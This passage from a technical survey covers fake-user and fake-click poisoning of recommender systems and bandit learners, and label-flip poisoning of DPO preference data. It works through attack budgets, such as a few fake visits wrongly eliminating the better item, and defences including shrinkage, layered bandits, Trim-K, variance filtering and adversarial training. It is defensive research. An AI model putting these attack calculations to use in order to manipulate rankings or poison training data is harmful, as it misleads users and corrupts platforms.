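| Amazon video | 0.0% to 12.1% | 0.4% to 13.0% | 19.0% to 30.9% |
| MovieLens | 0.0% to 0.4% | 0.6% to 2.0% | 24.7% to 29.7% |

On FilmTrust, 15 fake users added about eight percentage points regardless of the item's popularity. As a ratio, that same gain is an 827-fold rise for cold-start items and a 1.2-fold rise for warm ones. On MovieLens, which has far more ratings per film, cold-start items gained least.

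### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments also show that rare items gain a lot in proportion but little in absolute terms. Xie and colleagues injected 60 fake users, or 1%, into a larger MovieLens dataset and promoted five films at a time. With LightGCN as the recommender, one of their attacks raised the hit ratio from 8.1% to 13.3% for films in the most popular fifth and from 0.46% to 0.88% for the rest. The hit ratio of the less popular films nearly doubled, but the popular ones gained 12 times as many percentage points.

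They conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote, because sparse data leaves their vectors unstable and far from those of real users. That seems right if the goal is to reach a large audience. However, their unpopular group covers 80% of the films, so the result is weak evidence about items with only a handful of interactions.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer fake users, only ten, on Amazon book data. An ordinary attack failed to get books from the less popular half of the catalogue into anyone's top 20 on two of three recommenders, and barely did so on the third. It did this poorly even though the fake users probably supplied most of the data about most of these books, since the average book had only about eight interactions.

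Their own method also promotes a second book that more easily interests the chosen audience. It puts both books in the fake histories, so the recommender learns to associate them. This raised the hit ratio of the less popular books to between 0.07% and 0.15%.

A link to a popular item can matter even more in recommenders that generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) fabricated 1% of the training histories. On one Amazon dataset, random histories that ended with the promoted item raised its hit rate by 0.1 percentage points. Inserting a popular item just before the promoted one raised the hit rate by 43.3 points among users whose latest item was that popular item.

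### Denoising removes honest clicks first

Zeng and colleagues found on Yelp that sincere clicks on rare items can have high losses. Small-loss denoising discards high-loss clicks, so it can increase the proportion of fake clicks in a new item's data. Chen and colleagues at Kuaishou note that new items also have lower predicted scores and larger gradients, which some denoisers treat as signs of a mistake.

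The small-loss rule misses coordinated fake clicks only if the fake accounts outnumber the honest users who disagree with them. That might take thousands of accounts for an established item but only a few dozen for a new one. Suppose a new video has ten honest clicks from people with varied tastes and three from nearly identical fake accounts, so 23% of its clicks are fake. If a denoiser drops the five clicks with the highest loss, and all five are honest, the fake share rises to 38%.

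### Correcting labels on new videos

Chen and colleagues define a new item on Kuaishou as a video that has been out for at most 24 hours and has fewer than 50,000 views. Users seem to make more honest mistakes with these videos than with older ones. In the platform's logs, 37.7% more new videos fell in the top tenth of clickbait scores than in the bottom tenth. New videos were also more common in the last three positions of a session, where users often scroll past, than in the first three.

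Their method, DIF, keeps every logged event but adjusts its label using older videos:

1. Find the established videos whose content is most similar to the new one. The offline tests used five.
2. Predict how much the user would like each of them, from the dot product of the user's vector and the video's.
3. Average the predictions, giving closer matches more weight. The result is the pseudo-label $y^p$.
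4. Replace the logged label $\bar y$ with the blend $w\,y^p+(1-w)\,\bar y$.

The weight of the pseudo-label is

$$w=\frac{t}{1+t},\qquad t=r\,e^{-\alpha g},$$

where $r$ is the loss on the logged label, $g$ is the number of interactions the item has had, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the correction fades. DIF keeps $t$ below 1, so the logged label always has more than half the weight.

For example, suppose a user clicks a new video. The model had predicted a 40% chance of a click, and the estimate from similar videos is 10%. The loss is 0.92, so $w$ is 0.48 and the corrected label is 0.57. Once the video has enough interactions to reduce $e^{-\alpha g}$ to 0.1, the same click would get a label of 0.92.

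In a live test over five days in January 2025, DIF increased effective views of new videos by 2.3% and watch time by 2.9%, and reduced short views by 2.0%, which are substantial gains on a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Offline tests with LightGCN measured the share of held-out interactions with the rarest fifth of items that appeared in users' top 20 recommendations. DIF raised this share from 0.11% to 0.52% on TikTok data and from 0.19% to 0.33% on Amazon sports goods. The share for established sports goods also rose, from 6.4% to 10.9%, although DIF is designed to leave those labels almost unchanged, so some of the benefit probably has another source.

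The comparison left out the truncated loss and the other click denoisers discussed earlier, so it doesn't show how badly they perform on new items. It also covered only natural mistakes and random noise. An injector could probably get past DIF by using accounts whose histories match the video's subject. The label would then barely change, because each account's history with similar videos would be consistent with liking the new one. Fake interactions also raise $g$, which makes the correction fade sooner.

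### The price of asking for more evidence

A more direct remedy is to distrust extreme results from small samples. Shrinkage pulls an item's click rate towards a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing the item's own data. If the prior rate is $a$ and the site treats it as worth $s$ impressions, an item with $c$ clicks in $n$ impressions gets the estimate

$$\hat p=\frac{c+sa}{n+s}.$$

Suppose the average click rate on a site is 5%, the site uses this as a prior worth 100 impressions, and an item needs an estimated rate above 12% to reach the front page. An item with 10 clicks in 100 impressions now has an estimate of 15/200, or 7.5%. It needs 11 fake clicks to qualify instead of 3. For a cutoff of $q$, the prior adds

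$$\frac{s(q-a)}{1-q}$$

to the number of fakes, which is about 8 here. The addition is the same however much data the item has, so it matters a great deal for a new item and hardly at all for one that already needed 228.

Honest items pay for this protection with a delay. An item with a true click rate $p$ above the cutoff reaches the front page, on average, only after

$$n>\frac{s(q-a)}{p-q}$$

impressions. With a true rate of 15%, that is 234 impressions. An outstanding item with a rate of 30% waits for only 39, but one with a rate of 13%, barely above the cutoff, waits for about 700. The table shows the effect of a stronger prior.

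| Prior worth | Fake clicks to promote the 10% item | Average wait for an honest 15% item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | None |
| 100 impressions | 11 | 234 impressions |
| 1,000 impressions | 82 | 2,334 impressions |

Each additional fake click the injector needs delays the honest item by about 29 impressions. The delay can be longer in practice if a low estimate keeps an item from being shown at all, so live systems set aside some impressions for exploring new items.

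A site could instead refuse to rank any item until it has, say, 1,000 impressions. The item with a 10% click rate would then need 23 fake clicks instead of 3. But the outstanding item would have to wait as long as the others, and an injector could shorten the wait by supplying fake impressions too.

The $\lambda$ in regularized least squares is also a prior. It acts like $\lambda$ extra interactions with a label of 0, so it treats a rare item as probably unwanted. Raising $\lambda$ makes fakes less effective, but it also pushes recommendations towards already popular items.

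A prior based on similar items is fairer to good new items. If videos like the new one average a click rate of 11% instead of 5%, a video with a genuine click rate of 15% has to wait for only 34 impressions. But this prior also protects less against fake clicks, because the item with a 10% click rate now needs just 4 of them. Someone who can make an item resemble successful ones gets the higher prior.

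### Items with no history

Before anyone has watched a video, the system relies entirely on its prior. Short-video platforms often compute this prior from the cover, the title and some frames, and the cover and title are easy to edit. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, searched for edits a real uploader could make, such as a caption on the cover or three extra hashtags. They ran each edit through a simulation of the platform's video compression to check that it survived.

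On a public dataset of short videos, the best edits moved a new video up by an average of 32 percentile points among users with no connection to its subject. The share of those users who had the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. Random words moved it up by 25.7 points, so most of the gain came from finding edits that the model overrated, regardless of their meaning.

Training the model to resist such edits made its recommendations worse. One version, which penalised any rise in score after an edit, also disadvantaged honest uploaders. When they repeated a video's own title on its cover, the video's rank fell by about 40 percentile points, compared with about 10 in the undefended system.

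Wang and colleagues ranked new videos mainly on their footage, with any text masked, and strictly limited the influence of the cover and title. This cut the gain from edits by 81%. It also improved recommendations of new videos, raising the share of relevant ones in the top 100 from 11% to 17%. The quality of the combined list of new and old videos stayed within 4% of the original.

Footage is harder to fake than a title but easy to copy. When the experimenters replaced half of a video with clips from a popular one, a model that used only footage ranked the edited video 23.6 percentile points higher for the popular video's audience, compared with 9.8 for the undefended model. The experimenters consider this a proper response to a real change in content, but an uploader who stole the clips would get the same boost.

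## Fake feedback while the system is still learning

When a recommender learns as it runs, its estimates determine which items people see, and so what data it collects next. Fake clicks can move an item to a higher position, where it attracts genuine clicks that fill the log with further data in its favour.

In the earlier example of position bias, 90% of visitors notice the first slot and 30% notice the fifth. Of those who notice each item, 10% click A and 20% click B. Suppose the site has 1,000 visitors a day and gives the first slot to whichever item had more clicks the day before, and the fifth slot to the other. With B on top, B gets 180 clicks and A gets 30. If an injector adds 151 fake clicks to A one day, A's total rises to 181 and it takes the first slot the next day. A then gets 90 genuine clicks a day and B gets 60, so A stays there. The site loses 60 genuine clicks a day, or 21,900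 in a year. Deleting the fake accounts a week later wouldn't help, because the ranking would already depend only on genuine clicks from the day before.

Dividing out the effect of position would reveal the mistake, since B's 60 clicks in the fifth slot correspond to 180 in the first. But this correction works only while the site still shows B, because an item that nobody sees produces no data to correct.

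### Learning by choosing

Theorists study this problem with the bandit model, named after slot machines. On each of $T$ visits, a site picks one of $N$ items to show and observes the response to that item only. If item $i$ has a true click rate of $\mu_i$ and the best item has a rate of $\mu^*$, the regret is the number of clicks the site expects to lose by not always showing the best item:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mu^*-\mu_{i_t}\bigr),$$

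where $i_t$ is the item shown on visit $t$.

A standard method, active arm elimination, starts by showing all items equally often. After $n$ showings, it gives an item's click rate a margin of error of about $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ on each side. It permanently drops an item once the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. With $T$ = 1,000,000 visits and two items whose true rates are 20% and 10%, the worse item is dropped after about 5,500 showings of each. Each showing of the worse item loses 0.1 clicks on average, so the regret is about 550 clicks.

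Now suppose fake visitors arrive first, click the worse item whenever they see it and never click the better one. After 56 showings of each, the recorded click rates are 100% for the worse item and 0% for the better one. The ranges no longer overlap, so the site permanently drops the better item. The attack uses 112 fake visits, about 0.01% of the traffic, and the site loses about 100,000 clicks.

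Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measured such attacks by a corruption budget, which this literature writes as $C$. Let $r_i^t$ be the genuine response that item $i$ would get on visit $t$, and $\tilde r_i^t$ the response after the adversary's change. Then

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\,\bigl|\tilde r_i^t-r_i^t\bigr|.$$

For clicks, this is at most the number of visits the adversary controls, which is 112 in the example. Lykouris and colleagues describe this kind of click fraud, in which a bot keeps making searches that trigger a rival's advertisement but never clicks it, so the advertisement appears unpopular.

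Another standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), never formally drops an item. It shows the item whose range has the highest upper end, which favours items with little data because their ranges are wider. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, point out that UCB recovers quickly when fakes only inflate a bad item, because the site keeps showing that item and soon learns its true rate. Making a good item look bad, however, does lasting damage. In a fixed log, promoting an item often takes fewer fakes than demoting its rival, but in a system that learns as it runs, demoting the rival may have more effect per fake.

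The attack uses two products. Every real customer would click the first, and half would click the second. For the first $2\ln^2T$ visits, fake users click nothing, so UCB shows both products about equally often and records no clicks for either. For the next $2\ln^2T$ visits, they click the second product whenever it is on top, and never the first. With a million visits in total, that makes about 760 fakes. Under a common version of UCB, the upper bound on the first product's click rate never rises above 0.38 after that, while customers click the second half the time. The site therefore keeps showing the second product and loses nearly 500,000 clicks.

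### Layers that learn at different speeds

If a site knows $C$, it can widen every margin by $C/n$, the most that $C$ fakes can shift an average of $n$ responses. The 112 fakes can then no longer eliminate the better item. But the site decides more slowly even when nobody is attacking. In the two-item example, it needs about 9,500 showings of each item, which raises the regret from 550 clicks to 950.

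Sites seldom know $C$, so Lykouris and colleagues run about $\log_2T$ parallel copies of the elimination method, called layers. On each visit the site picks layer $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and only that layer learns from the response. Layer 1 handles about half of the visits, so it learns fast but also receives about half of the fakes. Layer 7 handles one visit in 128 and on average receives fewer than one of the 112 fakes.

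When a slow layer drops an item, all faster layers drop it too. Suppose layer 1 has wrongly dropped the better of two items. When layer 7 eventually drops the worse one, layer 1 drops it too and has nothing left to show, so the site uses the items that remain in the slower layers. The random choice of layer is essential because the adversary in this model has to commit the fake feedback before the draw. It knows the probability of each choice but can't save the fake feedback for the visits that a slow layer handles.

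Slow layers also take a long time to correct the fast ones. While a reliable layer gathers enough evidence, less reliable layers may run about $C$ times as often and repeat their mistake each time. The regret bound is therefore about $NC$ times the regret without fakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the two items, that would be $224\times550$, or about 123,000 clicks. The site would lose fewer clicks by showing the worse item to everyone, so the bound is informative only over many more visits.

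Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the multiplication with an addition. If item $i$ has a click rate $\Delta_i$ below that of the best item, their bound is

$$O(NC)+\tilde O\Bigl(\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\Bigr),$$

where $i^*$ is the best item and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Leaving out constants, the example gives $224+550$, or 774 clicks.

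Their method, BARBAR, divides the visits into epochs that grow about fourfold each time. In each epoch it shows an item in proportion to $1/\hat\Delta_i^2$, where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the item's estimated shortfall. An item that seems to trail by 0.5 gets one twenty-fifth as many showings as one that seems to trail by 0.1, but no item disappears. BARBAR also bases each epoch's estimates only on data from the epoch before. If $C_m$ fakes fall in an epoch of $N_m$ visits, they shift the estimated click rates by at most about $2C_m/N_m$. The next epoch is about four times as long, so the resulting loss there is at most a small multiple of $C_m$ for each item. To keep suppressing a good item, the injector would need about four times as many fakes in each epoch as in the one before.

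The constants in the proof are large. With two items, a million visits and a 1% risk of failure, the published version shows each item more than 10,000 times in the first epoch alone.

Some loss proportional to $C$ is unavoidable. Suppose every visitor would click one item and none would click the other, but an adversary makes the two look identical for the first $C$ visits. The site can only guess during those visits, so it loses $C/2$ genuine clicks on average.

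The additive form has become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), and researchers have extended it to systems that predict the response from descriptions of the user and the item. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers a stronger adversary, who sees both the system's choice and the genuine response before deciding whether to falsify it. This adversary can save the budget for the visits where a false response does the most harm.

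### Fake clicks in a ranked list

Most sites show a list rather than a single item. In the cascade model, which Golrezaei and colleagues use, a customer reads from the top, clicks the first acceptable product and leaves, but may give up after any position. A click on the fifth product therefore implies that the customer saw and rejected the four above it. One fake click there adds a success for the fifth product and a failure for each of the other four.

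Correcting the damage takes time because the site can't choose which products customers examine. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of a click, customers stop looking once they click, and 30% of the rest give up after each position. About one customer in ten then reaches fifth place, so a good product stuck there gets genuine feedback at about a tenth of the rate of the product on top.

A list of ten products has 3.6 million possible orders, too many to test separately, so Golrezaei and colleagues compare products in pairs. Their first method assumes the number of fakes is known and widens each product's margin by $C/n$, as before. It records that one product beats another only when their ranges no longer overlap. The ranking follows all recorded comparisons, and among products that no other product is recorded as beating, it puts the one with the least feedback first. With $N$ products,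 the fakes add at most about $N^2C$ to the regret.

The second method doesn't need to know the number of fakes. It uses slow and fast layers, and the slow layers pass their comparisons down to the fast ones. The fast layers pass their feedback up with a small weight, because a slow layer alone would take too long to get feedback on the lower products. The method's bound multiplies $C$ by the other terms, but in simulations it did better than the first method.

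*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies short lists chosen from a large catalogue. Its methods combine layers with a separate elimination rule for each position, which rules out an item for position $k$ once at least $k$ others are clearly better. The bounds still contain $C$ as a multiplying factor.

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, bounded regret at about $NC$ plus the best possible regret without fakes. Their method splits an item's responses into random blocks and takes the median of each, which for clicks is a majority vote. It then averages the votes and calculates the click rate that would produce that average. A few fakes rarely change a block's majority. But majority voting seems poorly suited to low click rates. At a rate of 10%, a block of 21 responses has a majority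 of clicks about once in 740,000 blocks, so nearly every vote is 0 and the true rate is hard to estimate from their average.

Ghaffari and colleagues turned ratings into click probabilities and simulated 40,000 visits, with up to 25% corruption. Their method had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens at every corruption level from 5% up. On Last.fm, a method by Xie and colleagues was slightly better at 20% and above. Ghaffari and colleagues also adapted a version of BARBAR to lists, and it did much worse than its bound suggests. It updates only between epochs, so when the corruption stopped partway through an epoch, it kept using the old estimates until that epoch ended.

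### Early and late corruption

Ghaffari and colleagues put all the corruption at the start, where they expected it to do most harm. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly. In their synthetic test, the site chose five of 500 items for each of a million visitors. During 100,000 of the visits, an adversary could erase clicks on any item except the least attractive one. These visits either all came at the start or were spread out as the first 10,000 of every 100,000. The MovieLens test had twice as many visits and the same share of corruption. The table gives the regret in thousands of clicks, averaged over ten runs.

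| Method | Synthetic, spread out | Synthetic, early | MovieLens, spread out | MovieLens, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC (robust, knows $C$) | 2.5 | 68.9 | 4.2 | 24.3 |
| CascadeRAC (robust) | 4.9 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 66.3 |
| CascadeUCB | 23.3 | 134.5 | 208.5 | 114.8 |
| CascadeUCBV | 27.3 | 89.6 | 403.2 | 314.9 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 29.4 | 97.8 | 79.6 | 186.5 |
| RBA | 31.3 | 81.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |

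On synthetic data, early corruption was worse than late corruption for all six methods, by factors of 2.6 to 28. The robust methods had the lowest regret in both cases but were the most sensitive to timing. Xie and colleagues explain that these methods never bring back an item they have dropped, so bursts of fake feedback have little effect once the bad items are gone.

Early corruption is usually more harmful, though not for every method and dataset. On MovieLens, CascadeUCB and CascadeUCBV did better when the corruption came early. This may be because they never drop items, so each new burst could mislead them again, but CascadeKL-UCB doesn't drop items either and it did worse with early corruption. On a platform that adds items every day, the system is always in the early phase of learning about some of them.

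### A fixed share of coordinated users

A bound that grows with $C$ offers little protection when a fixed share of users is fake, because $C$ then grows as fast as the traffic. *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) uses two facts that the budget model ignores: the site knows which account sent each response, and fake users can't alter other users' responses. The paper assumes that all honest users have the same tastes, which depend on the situation, such as the search term.

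Their proof of what remains impossible works like the earlier one about two click rates. When honest users like one item slightly more than the rest, the fakes can respond to it so that all items look equally popular, as long as each user makes few visits. If a share $\varepsilon$ of users is fake and there are $S$ equally common situations, $A$ items and $n$ visits per user, no method can reliably get the error below about

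$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\min(S,A)}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With one situation, this is the same order of error that Qiao and Valiant found when they grouped labels by user. More situations and items make it worse, because each user provides less evidence about any one combination.

Collecting more data from each user lowers this limit, but signing up more users doesn't unless their number becomes astronomically large. With 5% fake users, 100 situations and 1,000 items, the limit is about 2.5 percentage points after 400 visits per user and half that after 1,600.

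For a site with few situations, Kwon and colleagues assign each user to one item at random, show that item repeatedly, average each user's responses and discard the most extreme averages. At 5% contamination, this takes about 20 times as many visits per user as the lower limit, again ignoring constants. In a simulation with 500 users, a small share of fakes made a method designed for a fixed budget fail, while one that used account identities kept working. But few real services could show someone the same item hundreds of times, and honest users don't all share the same tastes.

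### Finding the fake users

In *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) allow for several groups of users with different tastes and try to identify corrupted users while the system runs. Their recommender learns the groups and gives less weight to responses it is uncertain about. The detector then compares the user's tastes, estimated from all their responses at face value, with their group's tastes, estimated using the reduced weights. It flags the user if the two estimates are too far apart. Once the system has learned the groups correctly, a flagged user is very likely to be corrupted, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the detector will find every corrupted user.

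In the experiments, corrupted users reversed their responses during the first 20,000 of a million visits and behaved normally afterwards. The table shows the detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen corrupted user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | After 200,000 visits | After a million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.599 | 0.855 |
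| MovieLens | 0.650 | 0.850 |
| Amazon | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| Yelp | 0.452 | 0.628 |

The final scores are good on three of the four datasets, but detection came too late to prevent the early damage. After 200,000 visits, which was 180,000 visits after the attack ended, the detector was only moderately better than guessing on three datasets and worse than guessing on Yelp.

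## Learning methods built for an adversary and what they cost

Some methods assume nothing about how false labels arise except a limit on how much an adversary can change. They try to keep the damage small whatever the adversary does within that limit. The methods below remove risky data, train the model to withstand disturbance, or calculate the worst damage an adversary could do.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

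In a log-linear model trained with DPO, reversing a preference pair shifts its gradient by a fixed vector $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two answers. Yang and colleagues score each pair by the length of that shift:

$$s=\beta\lVert v\rVert.$$

Reversing a pair changes only the sign of $v$, so the score is the same whether or not someone has tampered with the label. An engineer can therefore compute every score from the corrupted log. Their method, Trim-K, has four steps:

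1. Choose $K$, an upper limit on the number of reversed pairs.
2. Compute the score of each of the $N$ pairs.
3. Remove the $K$ pairs with the highest scores.
4. Train ordinary DPO on the rest.

Trim-K removes the pairs whose reversal could change training the most. It does not detect which pairs are fake, so many of the removed pairs will be genuine.

Yang and colleagues compare the result with ordinary DPO on the full, clean log. The average gradient differs by at most

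$$B+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The first term, $B$, is the defence bias, the error from discarding $K$ pairs even if every label is honest. The second is the surviving attack. In the worst case, all $K$ reversals fall on pairs that Trim-K kept, and the highest score among the kept pairs is $\delta$. If the removed scores add up to $S$, the defence bias is at most $(K\delta+S)/N$.

Suppose a log has 10,000 pairs and $K$ is 1,000. The removed pairs have an average score of 1.2, and the highest remaining score is 0.8. The surviving attack can then shift the average gradient by at most 0.089, compared with 0.12 if the engineer had removed nothing. But the defence bias can add as much as 0.20, for a total of 0.289. A guarantee calculated from the scores alone is always weaker than the one for plain DPO, because it contains $S/N$, the most that $K$ reversals can shift plain DPO's average gradient,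 plus two more terms. Trim-K helps only when the removed pairs would have had much the same effect on training as the remaining ones, so that the real bias is far below its limit.

A constant error in the gradient could increase the error in the model's weights at every step. If the loss has enough curvature, the weight error stops growing, and its final size is at most the gradient error divided by the curvature. The curvature may be tiny, so Yang and colleagues also test a version with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ to the curvature, but it also adds up to $\lambda R$ to the gradient error, where $R$ is the furthest the weights move from their starting values.

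The table shows how Trim-K did in the earlier experiment, in which 48,000 of the 160,000 training pairs were false. The numbers are distances from the model trained on clean labels, so lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

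Trim-K almost eliminated the damage from the highest-impact flips. This was the easiest possible test, because the attack flipped the same 48,000 pairs that Trim-K removed. The remaining loss of 0.018 comes from the missing data, since Trim-K lost the same amount on clean labels when $K$ was still set to 48,000.

Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence, with a distance of 0.335 compared with 0.289. It removed only 42% of the reversed pairs, so the share of false labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to 25%, and it also removed nearly 28,000 honest pairs. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so trimming contributed little of the improvement. The penalty also distorts the model when there is no attack. On clean labels it moved the model by 0.069, which is more than randomly flipping 30% of labels moved ordinary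 DPO.

A softer version of Trim-K gives the high-scoring pairs a small weight instead of removing them. It lost only 0.007 on clean labels. However, it protected less well against the highest-impact flips (0.064) and was still worse than plain DPO against targeted flips (0.320).

High-scoring pairs seem more useful than average, which makes sense because their two answers differ most. Yang and colleagues checked this by removing the same number of pairs as Trim-K at random, with the same penalty. This did less harm than Trim-K on clean labels and under random flips, but more harm under both attacks.

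Whether the defence helps also depends on the size of the attack, which an engineer may not know. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each, Trim-K with the penalty clearly beat plain DPO when the targeted attack reversed 20% or 30% of labels. When the attack reversed 5%, Trim-K with the penalty left the model at least twice as far from the clean one as plain DPO did.

### Looking for directions with too much variance

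Trim-K evaluates each pair separately, but fake data can look ordinary when each entry is checked alone. In the earlier example of user vectors with 64 coordinates, the 5% that were fake stood out only along the diagonal, where they were eight standard deviations from the centre.

Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and co-authors developed filters that find such directions automatically. A basic version, for honest vectors with a variance of about 1 in every direction, works like this:

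1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of all the vectors.
2. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most, which is the matrix's leading eigenvector.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each vector lies from the average in that direction. Remove those beyond a cutoff where fakes must outnumber honest vectors, and return to step 1.

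In the example, the variance along the diagonal is about 4, so the filter continues to step 4. The fakes lie 7.6 standard deviations from the contaminated average, so a cutoff at four standard deviations removes all of them, along with about one honest vector in 6,000. The variance then drops to about 1 and the filter stops.

Filtering works because an injector can't shift the average far without raising the variance. If the filter accepts variances up to 1.1, fakes that make up 5% of the data must stay within about 1.8 standard deviations of the true average, and can shift the measured average by only 0.09, compared with 0.40 without a filter. With enough data, this limit doesn't grow with the number of coordinates, as the median's error does.

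The guarantee requires the honest data to be stable. Let $\mu$ be the true average. For every direction $a$ of length 1, and for every subset $S'$ that keeps at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the honest vectors, two conditions must hold:

$$\Bigl|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'}\langle a,x-\mu\rangle\Bigr|\le\delta,\qquad \Bigl|\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{x\in S'}\langle a,x-\mu\rangle^2-1\Bigr|\le\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

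If deleting any small group of honest users hardly changes the average or the variance in any direction, the filter's error is at most a constant times $\delta$. For bell-curve data, $\delta$ is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, or 0.09 at 5% contamination. If the engineer knows only that the variance is at most 1, $\delta$ rises to about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 0.22.

These conditions are hard to meet for new items. With fewer than about 27,000 user vectors of 64 coordinates each, chance alone pushes the largest variance above 1.1. Real tastes are also correlated, so the variance among honest users differs between directions, and an engineer has to estimate it from data that may already contain fakes. A later variant filters the gradients of individual examples instead of user vectors, which extends the method to classifiers and other trained models.

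### Training recommenders on disturbed vectors

Fake accounts do their damage by moving the vectors of users and items. Adversarial training prepares a recommender for this by moving the vectors itself during training, in whichever direction makes the predictions worst. If $\Theta$ stands for all the vectors and $\mathcal L$ for the ordinary loss, training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal L(\Theta+\Delta).$$

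Here $\rho$ is the largest disturbance allowed and $\lambda$ sets how much the disturbed predictions count. In practice, each step uses the gradient to pick the disturbance $\Delta$, then adjusts the original vectors.

Suppose a user clicked item $i$ and not item $j$, and the model scores $i$ 1.0 higher than $j$. The two items' vectors are 2 apart. Moving the user's vector by 0.3 in the worst direction reduces the lead by $0.3\times2$, to 0.4, and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.51. Training therefore keeps widening the lead even though the ranking was already correct, and a fake account has to move the vectors further to reverse it.

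The standard version disturbs every user by the same amount. In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that this is wasteful because an attack usually reaches only a minority of users. They trained recommenders on the Gowalla check-in data with fake accounts present, and checked ten times during training which users had a promoted item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at every check. The users with the lowest loss were the most likely to be affected, probably because a model that fits someone's history closely also picks up the false links that fake accounts plant.

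Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) therefore applies larger disturbances to users whom the model currently fits well. The small-loss rule, by contrast, treats the best-fitting data as the most reliable.

A second method, PamaCF, sets the disturbance by the length of the user's vector $\mathbf w_u$. Zhang and colleagues derived it from their simplified recommender, in which longer vectors can tolerate larger disturbances before accuracy suffers. If $\bar w$ is the average length, a user's limit is

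$$\rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf w_u\rVert-\bar w}{\bar w}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.9$, the limit is 0.45 for a user whose vector has average length and 0.66 for a user whose vector is twice that long.

Both methods were tested against 1% fake users promoting five items that were in nobody's top 50 before the attack. The table shows the percentage of genuine users who had a promoted item in their top 50 afterwards, with matrix factorisation as the recommender.

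| Data and fake profiles | Ordinary training | Equal disturbances | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, popular filler | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, optimized (Rev) | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp, popular filler | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp, optimized (Rev) | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| MIND, popular filler | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

Equal disturbances made both attacks on Gowalla slightly more successful, while both personalized methods made every attack in the table less successful. Across all tests, attack success rates under VAT averaged 21.5% lower than under the best competing defence.

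Adversarial training also improved recommendations on clean data, which is unusual for a defence. On Gowalla, the share of held-out items that reached users' top 20 rose from 11.4% with ordinary training to 13.4% with VAT and 13.5% with PamaCF. On Yelp, it rose from 3.8% to 4.1% and 4.2%, respectively. The VAT paper suggests that disturbing the vectors corrects overfitting.

For a simplified recommender, the PamaCF paper also proves that a step of adversarial training leaves a lower error than an ordinary step, whether or not the data contains fakes. The proof compares the two methods after the same number of passes through the data. Adversarial training's second loss term makes each step larger, so part of the advantage may just be faster learning.

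Neither method guarantees a limit on the damage that a given number of fake accounts can do. The disturbance $\rho$ is a distance between vectors, and nobody has shown how to convert a number of fake accounts into such a distance. VAT's developers tested an attack adapted to their defence, but VAT did better against it than against the ordinary version. This suggests that the adapted attack was weak, since an attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack.

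### Certifying a learner against any injector

A learning method that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack that fits its assumptions. Earlier certificates covered adversaries who corrupt a dataset once, before training begins. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extended them to an adversary who watches a system learn and adapts each fake entry to the system's current state.

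Their learner updates its parameters $\theta$ after every new entry. With probability $\varepsilon$ the entry comes from the adversary, who can choose anything within a permitted range, and otherwise it is honest. The adversary wants to maximise some measure of harm $h(\theta)$, averaged over the long run. Let $\theta'$ be the parameters after the next update. For any function $V$, the average harm is at most

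$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Bigl\{\mathbb E\bigl[V(\theta')\bigr]-V(\theta)+h(\theta)\Bigr\},$$

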